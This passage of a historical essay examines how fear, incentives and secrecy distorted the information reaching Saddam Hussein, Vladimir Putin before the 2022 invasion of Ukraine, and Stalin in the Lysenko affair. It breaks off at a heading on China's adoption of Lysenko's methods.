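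Braut-Hegghammer adds that *principal-agent problems*, the difficulties of supervising subordinates who have their own interests, made the dilemma worse. In August 1995 Saddam ordered full cooperation with the inspectors, but according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's summary of a seminar she gave, Iraqi officials still acted as if they had something to hide.

The Iraq Survey Group describes a similar case from early 2003. Staff at the Military Industrial Commission did not believe that Saddam had decided to stop withholding information from inspectors. Ramadan had to speak to them for three hours to overcome their doubts. He also said that factory managers had blocked inspectors because they thought Saddam wanted them to, even though his policy had changed.

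These officials were probably trying to obey. Suppose a manager receives an order to open his files. If he hides them and the order is sincere, he can say he was protecting the state's secrets. If he opens them and the order is a trick, he may be executed as a traitor. Hiding them is safer unless he is almost certain that the order is sincere.

Saddam himself may have blocked some inspections in the late 1990s to protect the security services that kept him alive, so disobedience may not explain all the obstruction. Either way, Iraq's behaviour helped persuade American intelligence that the country still had the weapons.

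### The invasion of Kuwait in 1990

Advisers' fear of Saddam does little to explain why he invaded Kuwait in August 1990, because he barely consulted them. He had thought about the invasion for months, but according to the Joint Center for Operational Analysis, he discussed the decision only with his son-in-law. He then announced it to the Revolutionary Command Council, which approved it unanimously. Ramadan later said that he and Aziz had doubted whether Iraq was prepared, but others at the meeting remembered no dissent.

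Saddam had already formed his view of the United States. In April 1990 he told the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, in a recorded conversation, that Iraq was ready to fight America and would drive it out of the region. Arafat pointed out that the Americans had recently toppled the ruler of Panama in a single evening. Saddam replied that Panama was nothing compared with Iraq.

In another recording, from the autumn of 1990, Saddam explained that he had forbidden his intelligence services to draw conclusions about America from newspapers and political analysis. "That is my specialty," he said. They could still send him facts, but he did not want their interpretation of them. An officer with a sound assessment of how the Americans would respond was therefore under orders not to share it.

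Saddam received a clear warning after the invasion of Kuwait. Nizar al-Khazraji, the army chief of staff, who had taken no part in the decision to invade, reported that war with the United States was now inevitable and that Iraq would lose. At a meeting on 18 September, Saddam angrily stopped him before he had finished, and later dismissed him. Saddam seems not to have believed the warning, though the account is al-Khazraji's own, and he later defected. A brigadier general recalled that no senior officer then dared to suggest leaving Kuwait before the American deadline of 15 January 1991. If both accounts are right, Saddam rejected the warning before his officers fell silent.

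### How the defeat of 1991 became a victory

The American-led coalition bombed Iraq for more than a month and then drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. *Saddam's Perceptions and Misperceptions* (Woods and Stout, 2010) argues that Saddam's view of this war shows *motivated bias*, the tendency to see what one wants to see. He counted survival as victory. In March 1991 he told his commanders that nobody in history had endured such a bombardment, and that Iraq led the world in faith and tenacity. He later took some credit for President George H. W. Bush's election defeat in 1992.

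His officers did not invent this interpretation for him. In a 1991 study, the defence ministry admitted that the coalition's air power had "vastly outweighed" Iraq's air defences, that radar operators had been too afraid of missiles to use their equipment fully, and that pilots had often been afraid to fly. But it still estimated that Iraq had shot down between 44 and 150 aircraft, while the coalition initially counted 38 lost to enemy action. The ministry suggested that the missing wrecks were in Saudi Arabia or under the sea.

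Saddam then made it harder for his officers to speak frankly. In 1994 he gave his commanders the memoirs of the American and British generals who had defeated them, and told them to find and correct the errors. At a conference in November 1995 he scolded officers for relying on the Pentagon's figures. He calculated that the Americans were claiming about 100,000 hits with one type of missile, and demanded to know whether anybody had seen that many. He also asked, "Why do you give the enemy a free advertisement?" and objected that citing a high accuracy rate would discourage Iraqi soldiers.

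Hamdani says he told a conference on 23 December 1995 that American aircraft could find and destroy any large force Iraq built, so Iraq should prepare light infantry for a guerrilla war. By his account, Saddam pointed at the assembled officers and said that if Hamdani were right, they would all be dead. The other speakers were frightened and changed their presentations. The air force had been about to report that it would be finished by the end of 1996. Two days later it reported that its capability would increase.

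Hamdani says that "everyone started lying" in 1996 and 1997. He casts himself as the hero, but the recorded conference of the previous month makes his story more credible. He probably dates the lying too late, because ministers had been afraid to speak since at least 1982. Still, the false reports about the 1991 war seem to have followed Saddam's beliefs. By 2001, military intelligence had become, in Prendergast's terms, a yes-man. It was reporting that Iraqi missiles had effectively hit Israel's nuclear reactor and defence ministry, when they had killed two Israelis and mostly damaged apartments.

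Saddam may have been less deluded than he appeared in 1995. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis thinks his anger at Hamdani was mostly for show, because an honest assessment would have implied that Iraq had lost the war. He could have claimed victory in public while wanting better information in private, and he did order studies of how other countries had fought the Americans. But his officers had no safe way to find out whether his anger was real.

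### The decisions of 2003

Before the 2003 invasion, Saddam expected France and Russia to stop the Americans at the United Nations. If that failed, he thought the Americans would probably only bomb Iraq. If they did invade, he expected Iraqi troops to inflict losses heavy enough to halt the invasion, perhaps after the Americans had occupied the south.

Saddam based his belief that Americans could not bear casualties on real events, not false reports. The Americans had left Vietnam after about 58,000 deaths, whereas Iraq, by Hamdani's count, had lost at least 51,000 men in one battle against Iran. The Americans had also left Somalia after losing 19 men, by Saddam's count, and had fought Serbia from the air. But these events were a poor guide to what the United States would do after the attacks of September 2001. An adviser could have told him so, but only by challenging an opinion he had held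 for more than a decade.

Saddam's fear of a coup was also his own, and he had better grounds for it. His party had taken power in a coup, and members of the Republican Guard had plotted against him in the 1990s. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, rebels had killed thousands of party officials and loyalists. He kept the regular army farthest from Baghdad and would not let the Republican Guard enter the city or have maps of it. Senior officers avoided even social meetings because they worried that the security services would suspect a plot.

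The way Saddam fought the war suggests that he sincerely held these beliefs. In 1991 broken bridges had delayed the troops he sent to crush the uprising, so in 2003 he forbade commanders to destroy bridges without his approval, and the Americans used the bridges to reach Baghdad. He also ordered aircraft hidden in palm groves or buried in sand to save them for later. Neither decision would have made sense if he had expected to lose power within weeks. Woods and Stout add that his public boasts closely matched what he told his officers in private.

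Some disagreement did reach Saddam. In October 1994, when he wanted to invade Kuwait again, several division commanders gently warned him that their forces could not fight the Americans. He told them they were thinking about numbers when this was a "spiritual battle", but punished nobody. In 2002 Aziz persuaded him to cut from a speech the claim that the United States would not attack, though Saddam made the same claim publicly a month before the war. He also turned down requests from Qusay and some officers to mine the Gulf and strike Kuwait first, because he did not want Iraq to be blamed for starting a war. People could propose tactics to him, and occasionally question his optimism, but they rarely changed his mind about the Americans.

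Withholding information did more to mislead Saddam about his own army. In December 2002, several Republican Guard commanders decided to tell him how weak it was. Before the meeting, his secretary told them, "You must make him happy," and they lied to him again. When Saddam presented a new plan for defending the country that month, most of his generals applauded it. Hamdani told Qusay that the plan for Baghdad would not work, and Qusay replied that his father had already approved it. Hamdani wanted to fight inside the cities, where American technology would be less useful. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis thinks this would probably have caused many more coalition casualties without changing the outcome.

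Aziz blamed the army's lies for Saddam's belief that Iraq could deter an attack. The lies probably made him more confident, but the truth about his army would not have changed his view that the Americans lacked the will to reach Baghdad. Some senior officers seem to have shared that view. The air force commander said after the war that he had expected the Americans to carry out some operations in the south and go home.

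Once the invasion began, commanders reported one success after another, and when gloomier reports got through, Saddam and Qusay dismissed them or thought them exaggerated. By 30 March, American tanks were a hundred miles south of Baghdad, refuelling for the final advance. That day Saddam's secretary told the foreign minister to inform France and Russia that Iraq was winning and would accept only an unconditional American withdrawal.

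## Russia's plan to invade Ukraine in 2022

Nobody has captured the Kremlin's papers, as happened with Saddam Hussein's after he lost power, so accounts of why Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 rely on intercepted messages, leaked documents and interviews. Much of this material comes from Ukrainian or Western intelligence services. It contains a good deal about what Russian planners expected, but much less about what anyone told Putin.

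### What the planners expected

Putin met Imran Khan, then prime minister of Pakistan, on the first day of the war and told him it would be over in a few weeks, according to *A war foretold* (The Guardian, 2026; reprinted in the Taipei Times), an investigation based on more than 100 interviews. The Russian army expected to control most of Ukraine within days. It left the power supply and mobile networks working to make the occupation easier, and the Ukrainians used both to organize their defence.

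Russia meant to paralyse the government in Kyiv and persuade isolated units to give up, without needing a formal surrender, according to *Preliminary Lessons from Russia’s Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2023), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Agents inside the Ukrainian state would stop answering messages or leave their posts, cutting local commanders off from the capital. Other agents would urge those commanders not to waste lives resisting a larger force. Russian columns had 13 to 18 hours to reach their positions around Kyiv, and they lacked proper supplies of fuel and ammunition because the planners had not seriously considered a long fight. The plan came close to working in parts of southern Ukraine.

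The Federal Security Service (FSB), which handles security inside Russia and spies on the former Soviet republics, was to help install a new government. Miller and Belton (2023) describe its preparations in *Russia’s spies misread Ukraine and misled Kremlin as war loomed*, a Washington Post investigation first published in August 2022. Days before the invasion, FSB officers told informants in Kyiv to leave the city and hand over their flats. One senior officer asked for the address of a flat near the river. People seldom arrange housing in a city where they expect a battle, so these officers probably believed their own forecasts.

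### Where the optimism came from

The FSB's Fifth Service, which covers Russia's neighbours, supplied much of the political forecast. It apparently received orders in July 2021 to plan the occupation, and Watling and colleagues say its Ukraine section grew from about two dozen staff to more than 200. The same people now had to judge whether Ukrainians would resist and to prevent that resistance. An officer who predicted strong resistance would have been admitting that years of expensive work had failed.

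The FSB's sources also gained from giving optimistic reports. Former Ukrainian officials had fled to Moscow after protesters overthrew President Viktor Yanukovych in 2014, and Watling and colleagues think they had a clear motive to tell the Kremlin to proceed. Agents in Ukraine exaggerated their influence. According to Miller and Belton, some took the FSB's money and did nothing once the fighting started. Viktor Medvedchuk, a leader of Ukraine's main pro-Russian party, was a close friend of Putin and could bypass the FSB by speaking to him directly. Officials citing monitored communications said he was the most prominent of those assuring Moscow that President Volodymyr Zelensky was weak and that Ukrainians would welcome Russian troops.

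Exaggerations compound as they move up a hierarchy. If an agent, his handler and the handler's department each raise an estimate by 20 percent, the final figure is 73 percent too high, although nobody has exaggerated very much. As with Saddam's weapons scientists, greed and hope could lead people to do this even if they weren't very afraid.

Fear was probably a factor too. In interviews with a Russian journalist in 2022, FSB officers said colleagues locked serious information in a safe until the leadership asked for it, because people who reported unwelcome news did not get promoted. However, the officers spoke anonymously, when many in the FSB wanted the Fifth Service punished.

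Putin also had his own reasons for confidence. In February 2014, Russian helicopters and transport aircraft flew special forces into Crimea, and Ukraine's air defences did not fire because the leaders of its general staff refused to give the order. Watling and colleagues think the small group that planned the 2022 invasion hoped to repeat this success.

### What the FSB's surveys found

The FSB had better information than its forecasts suggest. Miller and Belton obtained the results of two polls by a firm with close ties to the agency. In the first, from April 2021, 84 percent of Ukrainians said they would regard a further Russian advance as an occupation, and 2 percent as a liberation. In the second, from late January 2022, 48 percent said they were ready to defend Ukraine.

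RUSI's *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes*, published the day after the invasion, examines another survey, which the Fifth Service commissioned in February 2022. Only 27 percent of Ukrainians trusted the office of the president, 11 percent trusted parliament and 8 percent trusted political parties. Forty percent said they would not defend the country, and about half of them said they would "adapt and survive" if war came. But 68 percent trusted the army, and 51 percent thought it could repel an invasion.

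An honest analyst could have misread some of these figures. Ukrainian officials saw the 48 percent as millions of people ready to fight, but the FSB may have seen a minority. Before anyone knew how the war would go, RUSI's researchers thought Russia had a good chance of destroying the institutions Ukrainians trusted and replacing the rest. They also warned that a peacetime survey is a poor guide to how people will feel once bombs are falling.

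It's much harder to read 2 percent as a welcome, yet officials told Miller and Belton that the FSB kept assuring the Kremlin that Ukrainians would welcome Russia's army. According to the Taipei Times, a Western intelligence service obtained Russian estimates that only 10 percent of Ukrainians would fight. Even 10 percent would have been about 4 million people, and European analysts thought the invading force was far too small to handle them. A planner could have spotted this problem without better data.

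Both sets of survey documents came through Ukrainian intelligence, which has an interest in making the FSB look foolish. Western officials corroborated key details for Miller and Belton, and RUSI's researchers saw the original papers and tried to verify them. The surveys are therefore fairly good evidence of what the FSB could have known. Nobody has published the reports the FSB sent to Putin or his response to them, and Miller and Belton say it is unclear whether the Kremlin received an accurate account of the polls. Historians have Stalin's handwritten notes on the warnings he rejected, but they have no similar records for Putin, so they cannot tell how much the FSB withheld and how much he refused to believe.

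### The American statement of March 2022

Five weeks into the war, White House communications director Kate Bedingfield said that advisers were misinforming Putin about how badly his army was performing, and that he "felt misled" by the military (*Press Briefing by Communications Director Kate Bedingfield*, 2022). She said they were also too frightened to tell him how much damage sanctions were doing. Madhani and Merchant (2022) reported in *Putin’s ‘yes men’ advisers are lying to him about the invasion* that American intelligence had concluded Putin did not even know his army was using and losing conscripts.

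The official who briefed reporters gave no underlying evidence, but said the administration hoped the announcement would prompt Putin to reconsider his options. Axios' *Putin's massive Ukraine blind spot* (2022) notes that the Western allies had repeatedly published intelligence to undermine his strategy. The head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, also said that Putin's advisers were afraid to tell him the truth, but Britain and the United States share so much intelligence that this may not be independent confirmation. The Moscow Times (2022) reported that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, dismissed the claims as a complete failure to understand.

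The statement may well have been true, since American intelligence had been right about the invasion. But it concerned what Putin heard once the war was going badly, so it is weak evidence about the advice he received before the invasion.

American and British intelligence had also expected Kyiv to fall quickly, though their analysts had no reason to fear Putin. One American official told the Guardian that the analysts had relied too much on Russia's own estimates of its forces, which Russian officers had an incentive to inflate. The Americans and British did expect Ukrainians to keep fighting as partisans after a defeat, whereas the FSB planned for a country that would mostly accept defeat. French and German analysts thought an occupation was bound to fail, so they concluded that Putin would not attempt it. Piotr Krawczyk, then head of Poland's foreign intelligence agency, had assumed that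 Russia's agencies would tell Putin that Ukrainians would not welcome his soldiers.

### A secret kept from the government

Many people who might have told Putin that the plan was unsound did not know about it. The CIA estimated that only a handful of non-military officials knew the details until very late. Two well-connected Russians told the Guardian's reporter that Peskov, foreign minister Sergei Lavrov and Dmitry Kozak, the Kremlin official in charge of Ukraine policy, had not been told. A small unit of the general staff, the Main Operations Directorate, drafted the plan without the knowledge of other senior commanders. Washington had a reasonably clear picture of the plan by December 2021, apparently before Lavrov did.

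The pandemic had isolated Putin further. When CIA director William Burns flew to Moscow in November 2021 to warn Putin of the economic and political consequences of an invasion, he could speak to him only by telephone. Putin ignored the warning and talked about an American warship that, according to his intelligence agencies, could hit him with missiles within minutes.

Economists inside the FSB could have assessed the same consequences, but the journalist Andrei Soldatov's sources in its economic departments said that nobody had asked them, as he and Irina Borogan report in *Is it True That Putin Was Misinformed About the Situation in Ukraine?* These officials were not withholding anything, and they may have been competent. Saddam had done much the same before he invaded Kuwait. When a ruler keeps a plan secret to surprise the enemy, the people he hides it from can't criticize it.

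### The Security Council meeting of 21 February

Three days before the invasion, Putin met his Security Council in the Kremlin, and state television showed the meeting. He sat alone at a desk, far from the members, and called them to a podium one at a time. Formally, they were discussing whether to recognize the independence of two "people's republics" in Donetsk and Luhansk, parts of eastern Ukraine that Russia had in effect occupied since 2014.

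Sergei Naryshkin, the head of the foreign intelligence service (SVR), stammered as Putin pressed him to speak plainly, then said he supported making the two territories part of Russia. Putin corrected him, saying the question was only whether to recognize them as independent, and Naryshkin hurriedly agreed to recognition. At the end Putin asked whether anybody had a different view, and nobody spoke. Soldatov and Borogan note that the Kremlin left Naryshkin's performance in the broadcast, and Borogan concludes that Putin wanted people to see it.

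A Russian insider told the Guardian's reporter that Naryshkin had information about Ukraine that contradicted what everyone else was saying. According to BBC's *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts*, RUSI believes that Naryshkin, the head of the SVR, had earlier asked Putin to delay the invasion and that Putin refused. Watling and colleagues write that senior intelligence officials recommended waiting until summer because Russia had not yet destabilized Ukraine as the plan required. This advice was useful, but it only questioned the timing and accepted that the plan could work.

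Kozak reportedly went further. A source close to him said that he fully realized only that day that Putin was preparing an invasion, told Putin off camera that it would be a disaster, and kept arguing with him alone in the hall after the others had left. If this is true, Putin heard a plain warning from someone he had known for decades and rejected it. But people close to Kozak have an interest in distancing him from a failed war. Watling and colleagues describe him as deeply involved in building Russia's networks of agents in Ukraine, and he called the Ukrainian president's office in the first hours of the invasion to urge surrender. He may have opposed the decision and then helped to carry it out. By the time he objected, the troops were already in position.

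Ukraine's security council met the next day, and its members showed some of the same deference. Zelensky had dismissed American warnings for months, and he remained unconvinced even after hearing an intercepted message in which a Chechen commander said his men would soon be in Kyiv. "I guess everyone decided that the safest thing was to agree with the president," a senior Ukrainian official recalled. This supports the view that all hierarchies reward agreement. But Ukraine's army chief and defence minister argued for martial law at the meeting. When they lost the argument, the army chief and his generals moved some units anyway, risking prosecution. Nobody has reported Russian generals doing anything comparable to avert their own army's disaster.

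### Two retired officers who predicted a hard war

On 3 February 2022, the retired colonel Mikhail Khodarenok published an article ridiculing Russian commentators who expected an easy victory. He wrote that they knew practically nothing about the mood in Ukraine and underestimated its hatred of Moscow. He predicted massive Western arms deliveries and pointed out that large cities favour the weaker side. Leonid Ivashov, a retired colonel-general, had already published an open letter to Putin warning of tens of thousands of deaths. Days later, he told an assembly of officers that a war would make Russia a pariah, turn Russians and Ukrainians into permanent enemies and put Russia's existence as a state in doubt.

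Roger McDermott argues in RUSI's *Did Russia’s General Staff Miss Warnings of a Hard Campaign in Ukraine?* that the general staff must have considered the same dangers. Senior staff officers read the respected military journal that published Khodarenok's article, and if two outsiders could foresee a long war, the professionals surely could too. Khodarenok had also served during the 1990s in the directorate that later drafted the invasion plan.

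McDermott is inferring this from the published warnings, since the general staff has disclosed almost nothing. If he is right, the generals were competent enough to see the danger, which counts against selection as the main cause. They may have kept quiet, or warned Putin and failed to convince him. McDermott partly blames the FSB's poor intelligence, but he also thinks Putin underestimated Ukraine because of a run of successful military operations and contempt for the country.

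### Whether Putin wanted information

Soldatov, who has long reported on the FSB, doubts that its false reports mattered much. He thinks Putin considers himself an expert on intelligence and seldom trusts other people's conclusions. In his account, Putin wanted the FSB to help carry out the plan, in which tanks would cross the border, Zelensky would flee, crowds would demand a change of policy, and the people the FSB's Fifth Service had in Ukraine would take over.

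Watling and colleagues provide some support for this, concluding that the intelligence services were ordered to prepare an occupation by a certain date rather than to judge whether it was viable. Some CIA analysts also think Putin probably decided on the war in the first half of 2020, though the agency never established this. If they are right, he had already made up his mind before the surveys of 2021 and 2022. The surveys could still have stopped him, but they did not mislead him into the decision.

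Still, Putin had to believe that an invasion would cause a political crisis in Ukraine, and the FSB's confidence in its agents made this easier. Elena Grossfeld (2022) adds in *What does the War in Ukraine tell us about Russian Intelligence?* that Russia has no single authority to coordinate its rival agencies and reconcile their assessments. An analyst who doubted the Fifth Service's claims therefore had no obvious office to report this to, and what Putin learns seems to depend partly on his personal relations with the heads of the agencies.

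### What happened to Sergei Beseda

Soon after the invasion stalled, reports spread that Putin had arrested Sergei Beseda, the general who ran the Fifth Service, but the arrest remains unproven. Soldatov says Putin did jail Beseda but released him once people began to ask what had gone wrong with the plan. American officials told Miller and Belton in 2022 that they had good reason to think Beseda was still in his job, and a Russian politician close to the FSB agreed.

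Beseda's later career does not suggest disgrace. According to *You Broke It, You Fix It*, an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis, the government gave his son an important post at the end of 2022. Beseda continued to take part in sensitive talks with the Americans, who noticed that he now mainly carried messages for others. He left the Fifth Service in 2024 and became an aide to the FSB's director. The Kyiv Independent's *General Beseda resigns as head of 5th Service* gives the formal reason as his age, 70, and mentions a feud over senior posts. In March 2025, he joined the Russian delegation for talks with the United States in Riyadh, according to The New Times' *Former head of the Fifth Service of the FSB, Sergey Beseda* (2025).

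In the model that Egorov and Sonin named after this war, a ruler who survives punishes an adviser who told him all was well when it wasn't. Putin may have spared Beseda because a public punishment would have confirmed that the war was a mistake, or because he thought Beseda had done as asked. Either way, other officials could see that misjudging Ukraine had not ruined the man most responsible for reporting on it.

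### Reports from the front

Soldatov says that after the failure in Kyiv, the general staff replaced the FSB as the main source of reports on Ukraine. Ukrainian officials told Miller and Belton that Putin had not sidelined the FSB. If Soldatov is right, Putin at least recognized that he needed a different source. But the general staff was running the war, so it had the same conflict of interest as the Fifth Service, which had reported on the success of its own agents before the invasion.

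Watling and colleagues saw few signs by early 2023 that the intelligence services had become more honest. The services competed for Putin's favour, exaggerated their prospects and blamed one another for failures, which made it hard to learn from them. Military intelligence kept sending targets to the missile forces even when it had no current information, and some missiles hit places that had not been military sites for many years.

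In November 2025, Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, told Putin that Russian troops had taken Kupiansk, a city in north-eastern Ukraine. Ukraine denied it, and in December Zelensky filmed himself at the entrance to the city, which he could hardly have done if the Russians had firmly controlled it. Gerasimov made his claim in public, when Russia wanted foreign governments to think its victory was inevitable, so Putin may have known that it was exaggerated. He may also have believed it, as Saddam believed his commanders in 2003. A claim to have captured a city is easy to check, unlike an estimate of how a population will react to an invasion, and Putin had satellites, drones and several intelligence services to check it with.

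## Lysenko's biology in the Soviet Union and China

A theory of heredity is much harder for a ruler to check than the capture of a city, and if his scientists disagree about it, he has to decide which of them to believe. Stalin faced this choice in biology and in physics within a few months. He backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose theories were false, against most of the country's geneticists, but he left able physicists alone, and they built him an atomic bomb. Lysenko's ideas also spread to China, where Mao Zedong used some of them in the Great Leap Forward, a campaign of rapid industrialization and collective farming that began in 1958 and ended in the deadliest famine on record.

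### What Lysenko claimed

Winter wheat flowers only after a spell of cold, so farmers sow it in autumn and may lose it to hard frost. In the late 1920s Lysenko proposed chilling the seed and sowing it in spring instead, a method he called *vernalization*. The effect is real, and botanists in three countries had already studied it. Lysenko said it would greatly increase yields, but those botanists had not seen it do so, according to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019). He also made two broader claims.

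- **Plants pass on acquired traits.** Lysenko thought vernalization changed a plant's heredity, so that breeders could "retrain" a variety and its descendants would keep the change. Geneticists already knew this was false. Chilling a seed alters how that plant develops, but the next generation of winter wheat needs chilling again.
- **Plants of the same species do not compete.** In his 1948 report, which appears in the Marxists Internet Archive's *T. D. Lysenko Reference Archive*, Lysenko argued that Darwin had contradicted his own teaching by accepting Thomas Malthus's "reactionary" theory that living things multiply beyond their food supply. In fact, plants of the same species compete especially closely, because they need the same light, water and nutrients at the same time.

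Lysenko named his biology after Ivan Michurin, a popular fruit breeder who had recently died and whose main ideas had nothing in common with Lysenko's. By 1935 it was clear that vernalization took far too much labour and could even do harm, because treated seeds were less likely to germinate.

### Why Soviet leaders liked it

Stalin's collectivization of farming had produced a food crisis, and about 6 million people died in the famine of 1932 and 1933. His officials wanted quick results. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, geneticists offered new crop varieties within four or five years, while Lysenko promised them in two or three. Soyfer (2001) describes a wider gap, in which leading breeders insisted they needed at least 12 years and Lysenko promised new wheat and cotton in two and a half. Honest breeders could not promise results as quickly as Lysenko did. Nobody could prove at the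 time that he was wrong, and when one promise failed, he made another.

Lysenko, the son of a Ukrainian peasant, also had the right background for a government that wanted to replace the old educated class with specialists from worker and peasant families. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko* reports that he accused Soviet geneticists of slavishly following "bourgeois" biology. He blamed his failures on enemies, which suited Stalin, who was blaming enemies for many other problems. At a meeting in 1935, Stalin called out "Bravo, comrade Lysenko, bravo", according to *The Soviet Creative Darwinism (1930s–1950s)*.

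Lysenko told Stalin that organisms pass on traits they acquire, which Stalin already believed and Lysenko may well have believed too. A few biologists outside the Soviet Union still thought so, but even among them Lysenko's standing was too low to justify his rise.

### Questionnaires instead of trials

An agronomist can test vernalization by sowing treated and untreated seed of one variety on neighbouring plots, repeating this in many places and weighing the harvests. In November 1929 several leading breeders and plant scientists called the technique promising but advised thorough testing before farms adopted it. The authorities ignored this advice and ordered the technique's immediate use in 1931.

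Lysenko rejected statistics and relied heavily on questionnaires, in which collective farms reported how their vernalized fields had done. A farm chairman had good reason to report success, because the government had ordered the treatment and a poor result might look like sabotage.

Such forms can show a benefit even if nobody lies. Suppose vernalization does nothing, and the difference in yield between treated and untreated fields on the same farm is due only to chance, with a standard deviation of 150 kilograms per hectare. Every farm where the treated field did better returns the form, but only one in five of the other farms does. The average gain on the returned forms is then about 80 kilograms per hectare, or roughly 11 percent of a normal Soviet wheat yield at the time. Collecting more forms would only make the false result look more certain. When the breeder Petr Konstantinov and his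 colleagues ran proper trials in the early 1930s, they found almost no gain from vernalization.

### Vavilov's arrest and death

Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant scientist, had travelled to about 50 countries and built a unique collection of seeds for breeding. He was the first president of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences. After the famine, the agriculture commissar asked him to help Lysenko in every way he could, and Vavilov did so in good faith. The government removed him as president in 1935.

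Lysenko complained in April 1937 that the academy's new leaders gave him too little support. The regime shot the president and two deputies soon afterwards, and Lysenko became president in 1938. Of the academy's 52 full members, 12 were shot between 1936 and 1938. In June 1939 Lysenko and his chief ideologist, Isai Prezent, wrote to Prime Minister Vyacheslav Molotov that Vavilov's public statements were anti-Soviet. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in early 1943.

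Other biologists kept objecting to Lysenko's views. They still taught genetics, and after the war they sent the party's Central Committee many letters about his intolerance of criticism. Leading biologists attacked his views at conferences at Moscow State University in 1947 and 1948, and Yuri Zhdanov, the young head of the Central Committee's science department, criticized him in a lecture in April 1948. Fear had silenced some of Lysenko's opponents by then, but enough spoke out for Stalin to know that most experts thought Lysenko was wrong.

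### The session of August 1948

In October 1947, Lysenko wrote to Stalin asking for protection. He attacked genetics as a servant of racism and eugenics, and reported on the branching wheat he was growing from 200 grams of seed that Stalin had given him. He had promised Stalin a yield of 15,000 kilograms per hectare, about twenty times the usual 700 to 800 for wheat. Lysenko knew that earlier attempts to grow branching wheat on farms had failed. The country had just suffered another famine that killed about 2 million people, and Stalin needed food and somebody to blame. Stalin replied within days that Michurin's theory was the only scientific one in biology.

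Stalin then helped to prepare Lysenko's address to a special session of the agricultural academy. According to *Stalin och Lysenko* (Medvedev, 2003), the party secretary Georgy Malenkov sent the draft to Stalin's dacha on 23 July 1948 and brought Lysenko to the Kremlin on the evening of the 27th to get Stalin's approval. Stalin edited the draft closely. He cut a section on bourgeois biology and changed "bourgeois" to words such as "reactionary" in several places. He also wrote a mocking note beside a claim that all science depends on class, asking whether this included mathematics. Stalin therefore read Lysenko critically and could spot an absurd argument about science in general, but he shared Lysenko's mistake about heredity.

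About 700 people attended the session, which began on 31 July. Only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. In his closing statement Lysenko revealed that the Central Committee had examined and approved his report, and three of the eight immediately recanted. The others eventually recanted too, except Joseph Rapoport, whom the party expelled. That autumn alone, 127 university teachers, including 66 professors, lost their jobs. A later commission estimated that several thousand people were dismissed, demoted or removed from leading posts. Officials also had textbooks and experimental strains destroyed.

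Stalin's sources on biology then became much worse. At the session, the breeder Pavel Luk'ianenko had credited Michurin's biology for a high-yielding wheat that he had produced with genetic methods. Anyone judging Lysenko's theory by this wheat would have reached the wrong conclusion. As in 1941, Stalin's disbelief gave people who knew he was wrong a reason to hide it.

### Why Stalin spared the physicists

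Soviet philosophers and some physicists wanted a similar conference to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics as "idealist" theories. An organizing committee met through the winter of 1948–49, but the authorities called off the conference in March, shortly before it was due to open. Borinskaya and colleagues write that only the military importance of nuclear research prevented the conference.

Records of the committee's meetings survive, so the plan and its cancellation are well established, but the reason for the cancellation is less certain. In the best-known account, Lavrenty Beria, who ran the bomb project for Stalin, asked its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, whether the two theories were idealist. Kurchatov replied that if they gave up the theories, they would have to give up the bomb. Beria supposedly took this to Stalin, who said to leave the physicists in peace because they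 could always be shot later. These stories come from recollections recorded long afterwards, and no known document from 1949 gives Stalin's reason. The campaign was also partly a feud between physicists at Moscow University and their rivals at the Academy of Sciences, and the organizers had trouble agreeing on what to condemn, which may also explain the cancellation. The bomb was probably the main reason, since the first Soviet test was only five months away, but this is an inference.

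Stalin was in a much better position to judge his physicists than his biologists. Hiroshima had shown that the theory worked, and Soviet spies had supplied details of the American design that Beria could compare with what his own scientists told him. The test on 29 August 1949 would also show immediately whether the Soviet bomb worked, whereas a failed harvest could be blamed on the weather or a careless farm chairman.

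A poor harvest can have many causes, and even an honest ministry would have trouble separating them. Suppose national yields vary by 20 percent from year to year because of the weather, and a new method raises them by 5 percent. An official who compared harvests before and after its introduction would need about 128 years of data from each period to be reasonably sure that it worked. Field trials avoid this problem because neighbouring plots share the same weather, but Lysenko's supporters dismissed them.

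Stalin also had more to lose from bad physics than from bad biology. If Lysenko was wrong, peasants would go hungry, but Stalin's rule had already survived two famines. Failure by the physicists would leave him facing an American nuclear monopoly. Still, a ruler who listens to physicists about a weapon may not listen to them about slower dangers, such as a design flaw in a reactor.

### Lysenko's fall

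Lysenko's larger promises were easier to disprove, because a twentyfold rise in wheat yields would have been obvious without a century of data. By 1951 officials had told Stalin about Lysenko's failures. Prezent lost all his posts that year, and in 1952 Stalin let a botanical journal publish criticism of Lysenko's theory of species. Stalin might have dropped Lysenko altogether had he not died in March 1953. Nikita Khrushchev took over, and Lysenko won his support by again promising much higher yields.

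Physicists used their standing to help the biologists. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including heads of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter asking the party to end Lysenko's dominance. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy but stayed on as Khrushchev's personal adviser. From 1956 physics institutes set up genetics laboratories where geneticists could work without Lysenko controlling them. In June 1964 Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, spoke against admitting one of Lysenko's allies to the Academy of Sciences, and the members rejected the candidate by secret ballot.

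Khrushchev protected Lysenko until October 1964, when the Central Committee removed Khrushchev for other reasons. In 1965 Lysenko lost his institute, and a commission that inspected his experimental farm found that the results he had reported for its dairy cows were invalid. Soviet leaders corrected the mistake only because the party could dismiss its leader, which it could not have done to Stalin. Lysenko's appointees were harder to remove. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 session, was president of the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978.

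### How China adopted Lysenko's methods

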